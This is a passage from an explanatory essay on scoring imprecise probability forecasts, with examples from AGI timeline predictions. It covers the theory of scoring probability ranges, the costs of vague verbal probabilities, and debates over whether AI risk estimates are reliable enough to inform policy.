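No position gives forecasters an incentive to report both the range and the exact forecasts honestly. This picture applies to any rule that gives exact forecasts their usual Brier scores and has no penalties below 0. The three-step argument also applies to continuous rules that score exact forecasts differently.

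Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show in *Scoring imprecise credences* that a strictly proper rule would have to be discontinuous somewhere in every region of ranges, however small, so allowing a few jumps wouldn't be enough. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

### The argument with Joyce

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who thinks that accuracy makes credences rational and that unspecific evidence calls for a range. Joyce also thinks that a rational person should regard only their own credence as rational, which Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler call strict immodesty. It is the believer's counterpart of strict propriety. Joyce can't keep all three views if accuracy is a continuous numerical quantity.

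Joyce denies that a range must have a single degree of inaccuracy. The reader's inaccuracy might also be a range, from 0.49 to 0.81 if the milestone arrives. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that exact credences would then have the same problem. Someone who is confident that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany is right about the first and wrong about the second, and how to combine the two into one number depends on what you care about. They add that giving up single numbers would undermine the accuracy arguments, which Joyce helped develop, for having probabilities at all.

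They would give up strict immodesty instead. They think the reader should find 10–30% rational but may find other credences rational too. They add plausible conditions on how to measure accuracy. One, which they call Savage's Omelet Law, is that adding bad eggs can't improve an omelet. For example, if a claim is true, widening a credence of 99% to 90–99% can't make it more accurate.

Under these conditions, every measure must give a range the same penalties as a single exact probability inside it. The range's penalty for arrival must equal that of some exact probability in the range, and so must its penalty for non-arrival. If these were two different probabilities, any exact probability between them would be either better than the range in both cases or worse in both. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's conditions forbid that, so the two must be the same, which puts the range on the curve.

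Their measure may therefore rate 50% and 0–100% as equally accurate, and they admit that it would then be useless for getting people to report honestly. They accept this because they think the width of a range reflects the quality of the evidence. A historian who knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton chops has better evidence than someone who thinks every nineteenth-century president had them, but is no more accurate about Arthur's whiskers.

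Two other philosophers, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, instead took the theorem as a further reason to reject ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's position is more attractive to anyone who finds exact credences about AGI unreasonable. But it means giving up on scoring the width of a range, because an outcome shows how accurate a forecast was, not how good the evidence for it was.

### Keeping two scores apart

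Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's own solution was a lexicographic version of the Brier score. It gives each forecast several numbers and compares forecasts by the first, using later numbers only to break ties.

A simple rule of this kind asks the reader for a high end, u, and a low end, l, and scores them separately.

| | If the milestone arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the high end | (1 − u)² + 1 | u² |
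| Penalty for the low end | (1 − l)² | l² + 1 |

Suppose the reader follows the cautious rule and chooses the report whose worst expected penalty across both curves is smallest. The extra 1 in the top row makes arrival the bad outcome, so the worst expected penalty for the high end always comes from Ana's curve, which gives arrival a higher probability. On her curve the best answer is 30%, with an expected penalty of 0.51, compared with 0.52 for 20% or 40%. In the bottom row the extra 1 makes non-arrival the bad outcome, so the worst expected penalty for the low end comes from Ben's curve, and the best answer is 10%. The reader therefore reports 10–30%.

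This works only if the two penalties are kept separate. If they are added, the honest report has a worst expected total of 1.46, and giving 30% for both ends lowers it to 1.42. But a tournament that keeps them separate will, strangely, rank a forecaster with a very slightly better high end above one with a much better low end. The rule also depends on how the reader makes decisions. Someone who averages the two curves before deciding will give 20% for both ends.

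### Choosing a price for width

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, keeps a single number but adds a weight that somebody has to choose. A wide range is good at avoiding error, because it is likely to include a probability close to the truth. A narrow one is more informative, because it rules out more of the probabilities that are far from the truth. Konek's penalty is

α × (penalty of the best point) + (1 − α) × (penalty of the worst point),

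where α is the importance of avoiding error. With the Brier score, α = 0.5 gives the averaging rule and α = 1 gives the best-point rule.

At any α up to 0.5, every range scores worse than some exact forecast, whether or not the event happens. Above 0.5, every exact forecast except 0% and 100% scores worse than some range in both cases. At α = 0.7, the forecasts that no other forecast beats in both cases include 10–37.7%, 20–57.6% and 30–70%. The reader's 10–30% is beaten by 7.5–31.5%, whose penalty is 0.5851 rather than 0.5860 if the event happens, and 0.0337 rather than 0.0340 if it doesn't.

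A range survives when the odds at its high end equal the odds at its low end multiplied by (α ÷ (1 − α))², where the odds are the probability of arrival divided by the probability of non-arrival. For 10–30%, the odds are 1/9 and 3/7, so α must be about 0.66. Every range whose ends differ and lie strictly between 0% and 100% survives at exactly one weight α between 0.5 and 1. A range that starts at 0% or ends at 100%, such as 0–30%, doesn't survive at any weight between 0.5 and 1.

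Konek thinks a good scoring rule should exclude some ranges, because people who care more about avoiding error should have wider ranges. To get honest reports, you would first have to find out how much weight each forecaster gives to avoiding error. He points out that the ordinary Brier score also needs tailoring to the forecaster. For example, if the penalties were in pounds, someone with £3 and a particular kind of risk aversion would do best to report credences of 10%, 20% and 70% in three outcomes as 13.6%, 24.3% and 62.1%.

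Tailoring the weight to the person may still not be enough, because no single weight suits all the ranges that come from Ana's and Ben's curves. The reader's range for arrival by the end of 2050 is 75–90%, which needs a weight of 0.63, and the range for 2060 is 90–93%, which needs 0.55.

Konek's rule also rewards people who have exact credences for reporting ranges. At α = 0.7, Ana's expected penalty for an honest 30% is 0.21, but she can reduce it to 0.18 by reporting 15.5–50%. At α = 0.66, a person with an exact credence of about 18% would do best to report 10–30%. An organiser who received that report couldn't tell whether it came from someone undecided between Ana's and Ben's forecasts or from someone with an exact credence.

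*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) later proposed scoring people on the bets they would accept, penalising both accepting bets that lose and failing to accept bets that win. Konek aims to construct, for any consistent set of opinions, a scoring rule under which no other set is sure to do better. He says the paper makes progress towards this but doesn't achieve it.

### Drawing the weights at random

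Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) argue in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that earlier work left out the person who will use the forecast. Ana's curve may favour one report and Ben's another, and the reader can't choose between them alone. In their scheme, the decision-maker helps by announcing how she will combine the probabilities in the range. She then acts on the result and pays the forecaster a share of what the action earns.

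If the decision-maker announces that she will use the midpoint, the reader has no reason to lie but also no reason to report 10–30% rather than 20%, because both lead to the same action. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem affects every announced method that ranks one option above another when the first is better under every curve. Their solution is for the decision-maker to announce only the chance of each method beforehand, then choose one at random after receiving the report.

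For example, she might draw a weight w between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and use

w × low end + (1 − w) × high end

as her probability. Suppose she scores that probability with the Brier score, and the reader judges each draw by giving Ben's curve the weight w and Ana's the rest. If the reader misstates the low end by a and the high end by b, the expected penalty rises by (a² + ab + b²) ÷ 3. This is zero only if both ends are honest. Reporting a plain 20% would cost the reader about 0.003, and reporting 0–100% would cost 0.143.

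The scheme is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the reader adopting the decision-maker's weights. An honest 10–30% receives an average penalty, over all the draws, of 0.643 if the milestone arrives and 0.043 if it doesn't. A plain 20% receives 0.640 or 0.040, so it does better either way, as the theorem implies. A reader who cares only about the average payout would do better to report 20%. The scheme might suit an adviser who has agreed to weigh the decision as the client does, but on a public leaderboard it would favour people who give exact numbers.

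### Asking which forecasts someone would accept

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, to infer a person's range of probabilities from the exact forecasts they would be willing to submit. Those forecasts depend on how the person makes decisions.

| Forecasts the reader is willing to submit | Result for 2030 |
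|---|---|
| Any that is best on at least one curve | 10% and 30% only |
| Any that no other forecast beats on every curve (maximality) | everything from 10% to 30% |
| The one with the best worst-case expected score | 30% only |

The top row recovers the reader's two probabilities exactly, and maximality adds the probabilities between them. The cautious rule in the bottom row doesn't show the range. It picks only the point nearest to 50%, because a forecast of 50% gets the same Brier score whatever happens. Under a different strictly proper scoring rule, the forecast that gets the same score either way can be about 58%.

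Schervish and colleagues extend the method to whole cumulative curves by adding scores for many events. They prefer the approach in the top row because filling in the gap can create opinions that nobody holds. Suppose two experts agree that two events are independent. One gives them probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other gives 60% and 80%. Averaging their views gives the first event a 50% chance, but a 56% chance if the second happens. The average treats the events as related, although both experts think they are independent.

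None of this contradicts the 2012 theorem, because the method scores exact forecasts, not the range itself. A reader who falsely claimed to be willing to submit 5% would lose nothing unless somebody made them submit it. If an organiser picked one of the acceptable forecasts at random and scored it, the expected penalty would again be higher than the penalty for the average of those forecasts.

### Scoring ranges for AI

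An organiser could apply several of these rules today to any yes-or-no AI question whose deadline has passed, such as whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16%, which, taken literally, is a range of 16–100%. AI reached the gold-medal standard, so his range would get these penalties.

| Rule | Penalty for 16–100% |
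|---|---|
| Best point | 0 |
| Midpoint (58%) | 0.18 |
| Konek's rule, α = 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Average of the two ends | 0.35 |
| Treating it as exactly 16%, as Christiano did | 0.71 |

Christiano's exact 8% gets a penalty of 0.85 under every rule. Yudkowsky always does better, but depending on the rule, his penalty could be anything from zero to nearly as large as Christiano's. An organiser who chose the rule after the result could therefore decide how good Yudkowsky's forecast looked.

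If Ana and Ben's milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the organiser can score the reader's 10–30% range as a forecast of something that didn't happen. The organiser must wait to score the reader's 35–65% range for 2036 until the milestone arrives or that deadline passes.

Ranges of years are easier to score, because the interval score already works for them. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub scored predicted ranges of cases, hospital admissions and deaths with a weighted version of it. The Hub later combined the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, as Konek describes. Konek treats these ranges as imprecise forecasts, but they are ranges of a quantity, not of a probability.

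The most practical approach for AI questions is probably to ask for both a range and an exact number, and to apply the Brier score only to the number. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) describes a similar compromise for a medical expert system, where researchers turned imprecise assessments into exact ones before scoring them. It would be better to let AI forecasters choose the number themselves. A reader who trusts Ben more than Ana might choose 15% instead of the midpoint, and the Brier score would then test that judgement. The range would still describe the evidence, but it would not be scored.

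An organiser who wants to score the width of a range as well could use Konek's rule, but would have to announce the weight before anyone forecasts. With a weight of 0.66, the reader could keep the 10–30% range, but a weight of 0.5 would favour picking a single number. The organiser can't determine the right weight from past results, because the weight expresses how much they value avoiding error compared with being informative.

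## What is gained and lost without exact probabilities

Many people who write about AI timelines avoid exact probabilities and ranges. They use a word such as "unlikely", sketch several scenarios or decline to answer. They worry that a precise figure suggests knowledge nobody has, and that naming a year will embarrass them once it has passed. Both worries are reasonable, but avoiding numbers has drawbacks, some of which researchers have measured.

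### Declining to name a year

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues with an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose forecast of AGI centred on about 2050. The forecast used analogies with biology to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and Yudkowsky thinks people can learn almost nothing about dates from this method. When another character asks when he expects AGI, he replies that naming years is bad for people's thinking. He has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he fears the probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also worries about how AGI dates affect people's mental health, including his own.

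The fear about probabilities has some basis. The forum writer who gave AGI less than a 0.02% chance of arriving by the end of 2034 had put the chance at 0.1% a week earlier. The writer explained that 0.1% had been a bad translation of the same intuition, and that AGI had not become five times less likely in their view. Nobody should rely much on a number that can fall by four-fifths while the opinion behind it stays the same. But the writer discovered the bad translation only by writing the number down and comparing it with something.

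People who decline to state a probability still have one. Yudkowsky concedes that he must have some implicit distribution, or else his plans are incoherent, and that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050. That is a forecast, but it is hard to use because it fits both Ana's median of 2032 and Ben's of 2040. Once the milestone arrives, anyone can score Ana's and Ben's forecasts, but Yudkowsky's will be too vague to score.

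He recommends a policy instead of predicting a date. People without inside knowledge should assume they will get no more than two years' warning of AGI, and perhaps less. This is useful advice for anyone who can prepare early without giving up much. But it doesn't help someone choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one, because they need to know how likely they are to have ten years.

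When Yudkowsky was young, he wanted to build AGI by 2005 and had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". A critic later cited his early predictions about technology as a reason to defer to him less. Avoiding years protects him from more criticism of that kind, but he also can't earn much credit if AGI comes early. He did get credit for beating Christiano's forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad, because he had given a number.

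### What readers take the words to mean

In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he published a list that assigned numbers to such terms. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10.

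People who haven't agreed on a list like Kent's go on differing. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, reproduces a chart of what 23 NATO officers took various phrases to mean, with Kent's ranges shaded in for comparison. Philip Tetlock lists these ranges of meaning for some common phrases:

| Phrase | Range |
|---|---|
| Some chance | 5–42% |
| It could happen | 2–56% |
| A distinct possibility | 21–84% |
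| A real possibility | 22–89% |
| Probable | 55–90% |
| A slam dunk | 95–100% |

Phrases that express near certainty are fairly clear, but the ones people tend to use about AGI are not. "A real possibility by 2030" could mean Ana's 30% or something close to certainty.

Phrases that cover a wide range of probabilities also hide changes of mind. On 28 January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Hickman recounts that the Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. All three figures fall within Tetlock's range for Biden's phrase, so someone who had used it throughout would have given no sign that the estimated risk had doubled.

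*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a consequential misreading. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion by Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

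The Brier score measures the effect of such mistakes. Misreporting a belief adds the square of the error to the forecaster's expected score, and being misread does the same to the reader's. If you mean 12% and the reader hears 25%, the reader's expected score rises by 0.13², or about 0.017. Someone who believes 12% expects a score of about 0.106, so the misreading makes it 16% worse. If Kennedy took "a fair chance" to mean 60%, the misreading added 0.09, more than five times as much.

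### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

These losses would matter less if forecasters' numbers were no more informative than words. Friedman and colleagues tested whether they are more informative, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. The data included 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

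The team rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a category and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With two categories, every forecast below 50% becomes 25% and every forecast above it becomes 75%. This represents phrases like "we judge that", which show only that the analyst thinks something is likely. Three categories represent low, moderate and high confidence. Seven represent the lists of terms that American intelligence agencies recommend, and the team tried both an official list with unequal categories and one with equal categories.

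| | Average Brier score, exact numbers | Official seven terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

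Superforecasters, defined here as the top 2% of each year's participants, lost by far the most accuracy. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that coarse categories throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

The 562% average exaggerates the loss in accuracy because a few questions with tiny Brier scores can greatly inflate an average of percentages. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.005. That is about fifty times as high, but both scores are excellent. The superforecasters' median loss with two categories, 142%, is a better guide and still large.

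At the other end of the table, forecasters as a whole lost less than 1% with the official seven terms. So words can work well if there are enough of them and everyone knows what each one means. The method assumes that the reader knows the midpoint of every category. Kennedy did not, and misreadings like his would add to the losses in the table.

Rounding Ana's and Ben's forecasts for 2030 can erase the difference between them. With seven equal categories, Ana's 30% becomes 36% and Ben's 10% becomes 7%. The rounded figures average 21%, close to the exact average of 20%. With three categories both forecasts become 17%, and with two both become 25%. Their rounded forecasts would then get the same score after 2030, even though Ana thinks arrival by then is three times as likely as Ben does.

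However, the results don't justify forecasting to the nearest percentage point. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five. For the average superforecaster, Friedman and colleagues found no detectable loss of accuracy when forecasts were rounded into about 11 categories, each roughly nine points wide. For a typical forecaster outside that group, the number of categories was closer to four. These are cautious estimates of useful precision, because the test misses small losses. Still, they give much stronger support for distinguishing 30% from 10% than for distinguishing 30% from 31%.

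Coarser forecasts also sometimes scored better. When the team rounded forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the midpoints of those categories, the log scores of forecasters as a whole typically improved by 7.5%, because many had been overconfident and rounding moved their forecasts towards 50%. The superforecasters' log scores got much worse. Whether rounding would improve a forecast such as a 0.02% chance of AGI may therefore depend on which group the forecaster resembles.

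Exact probabilities aren't only for people who are good at mathematics. After controlling for overall accuracy, education and numeracy didn't predict who could make fine distinctions between probabilities, but an hour of training in probability did help.

### From eleven weeks to decades

Forecasters in the study made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. The losses from rounding were similar whether that gap was short or long, but no question ran for many years. The study therefore doesn't show how much precision carries over to AGI forecasts, which is the question DiGiovanni raises.

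DiGiovanni adds that many decisions depend on several uncertain quantities, so moderate imprecision about each can leave severe imprecision about the result. Suppose the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030 only if three independent things happen, and you can only narrow the chance of each to 40–60%. The chance of all three is then from 6% to 22%.

The study offers some indirect support for his caution, since forecasters who had answered more questions could make finer distinctions. Part of this is a statistical effect, because small losses are easier to detect in a larger set of forecasts. But practice may also have helped, and nobody has had practice forecasting AGI's arrival and then seeing the answer.

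But DiGiovanni's argument is about what people should believe, and it doesn't justify vague language. He says he isn't recommending decisions based on "vibes". Someone who accepts his argument and can't choose between Ana's forecast and Ben's should say "10–30% by the end of 2030", because "unlikely" would leave readers to guess both ends of the range.

### Plans that need a number

Governments often receive scenarios without probabilities. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence written for governments, the scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 range from a plateau to rapid acceleration. Ana, Ben and the forum writer could all agree with that. Such a wide range suits a document that has to reflect the views of many experts who disagree, and it discourages officials from planning for only one future. But almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove it wrong,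 so the outcome won't show how good a forecast it was.

A list of scenarios also doesn't show an official how much to spend. Suppose a precaution would save $100 million if Ana and Ben's milestone arrived by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. If it costs $20 million, it is worth buying only if the chance of arrival is above 20%. Ana expects a net gain of $10 million and Ben expects a net loss of $10 million, and the list doesn't help the official choose between their forecasts. If the precaution costs $5 million, both forecasters expect a gain, and if it costs $40 million, both expect a loss. An exact probability matters here only when the cost is between $10 million and $30 million, but the official needs at least rough numbers to know that.

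Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to do without such numbers when the subject is human extinction. They start from what a government owes the people it restricts. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it must be able to justify the ban to people who doubt the danger. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a doubter:

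- **Past cases.** Insurers can count the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing that has happened before is enough like extinction caused by AI.
- **A reliable theory.** Scientists can work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the many small ones that do. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.
- **A track record.** Forecasters who are good at predicting elections may be no good at predicting extinction, and it is very hard to test anyone's skill on rare events.

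They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows the probabilities but never reports one below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, the log score would need around 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of ranking the first forecaster higher, and the Brier score would need around a trillion. This is because luck with the questions affects the scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. Nobody will answer that many questions about AI, so the argument still holds.

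The estimates also vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. People who use numbers can still misunderstand one another. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

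Hickman, who works for Metaculus, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. One reader of their essay similarly objects that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to see how they can know which policies would raise it.

Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's examples shows by accident. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance of happening. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate, so the three figures can't all be right. If the person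 had instead called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely", and said an attack would make them "much more worried", no one could tell whether their views were inconsistent in the same way.

### How much of this applies to dates

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that much of their argument is weaker for forecasts of dates than for forecasts of extinction. They think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because milestones are neither unique nor rare and success in predicting some of them is evidence of skill at predicting others.

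The difficulty of testing very small probabilities mostly disappears, too. Suppose Ana and Ben answered 20 independent questions about AI, with Ana saying 30% and Ben 10% each time. If one of them was right about the probabilities, the results would typically favour that person by at least 10 to 1. Forecasts that give AGI a 0.02% chance would still be hard to test.

Forecasters of AGI dates still lack past cases and reliable theories to work from. Like Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise estimates of the computing power AGI will need that rely on comparisons with the human brain. Their main complaint about AGI forecasts, though, is that the event is badly defined. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer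 science, but they thought doing well in exams showed little about whether AI would replace workers. Dropping the number wouldn't fix this, since "parity is almost certain before 2040" is just as misleading to anyone who hasn't read the definition.

### A sentence for people who don't want a graph

Forecasters who are willing to publish a full probability distribution still have to answer friends who ask when AGI is coming. A reader of Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines didn't want to guess a single year and thought most people wouldn't understand a distribution, but listeners had found "it could well be between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

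This is much better than "nobody knows". It gives two dates, and "probably" implies a median before 2040, which someone can check. Ana could say it sincerely because she gives arrival a 20% chance before 2030 and a 76% chance before 2040, but Ben could not, because he gives it a 46% chance before 2040.

The first half of the sentence is weaker. "Can't rule out" fits Ana's 20%, Ben's 7% and even the forum writer's 0.02%, so a listener can't tell from it how worried to be. "Leading forecasters" is also doubtful. Ord's own median of 2038 is consistent with the sentence, but the median LEAP expert's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. It would be more accurate to name the forecasters or say that they disagree.

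Another participant proposed giving three dates, for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, as American universities do when they publish the range of their admitted students' test scores. The reader who had asked the question thought this would confuse more than nine out of ten people. That may be right, but Friedman and colleagues suggest adding numbers to ordinary language, which doesn't require three dates. Ana could tell her friends that there's about a one-in-five chance before 2030 and that it will probably happen before 2040. Her friends would have little more to remember than with Ord's sentence, and they could later check whether she had been right to worry.
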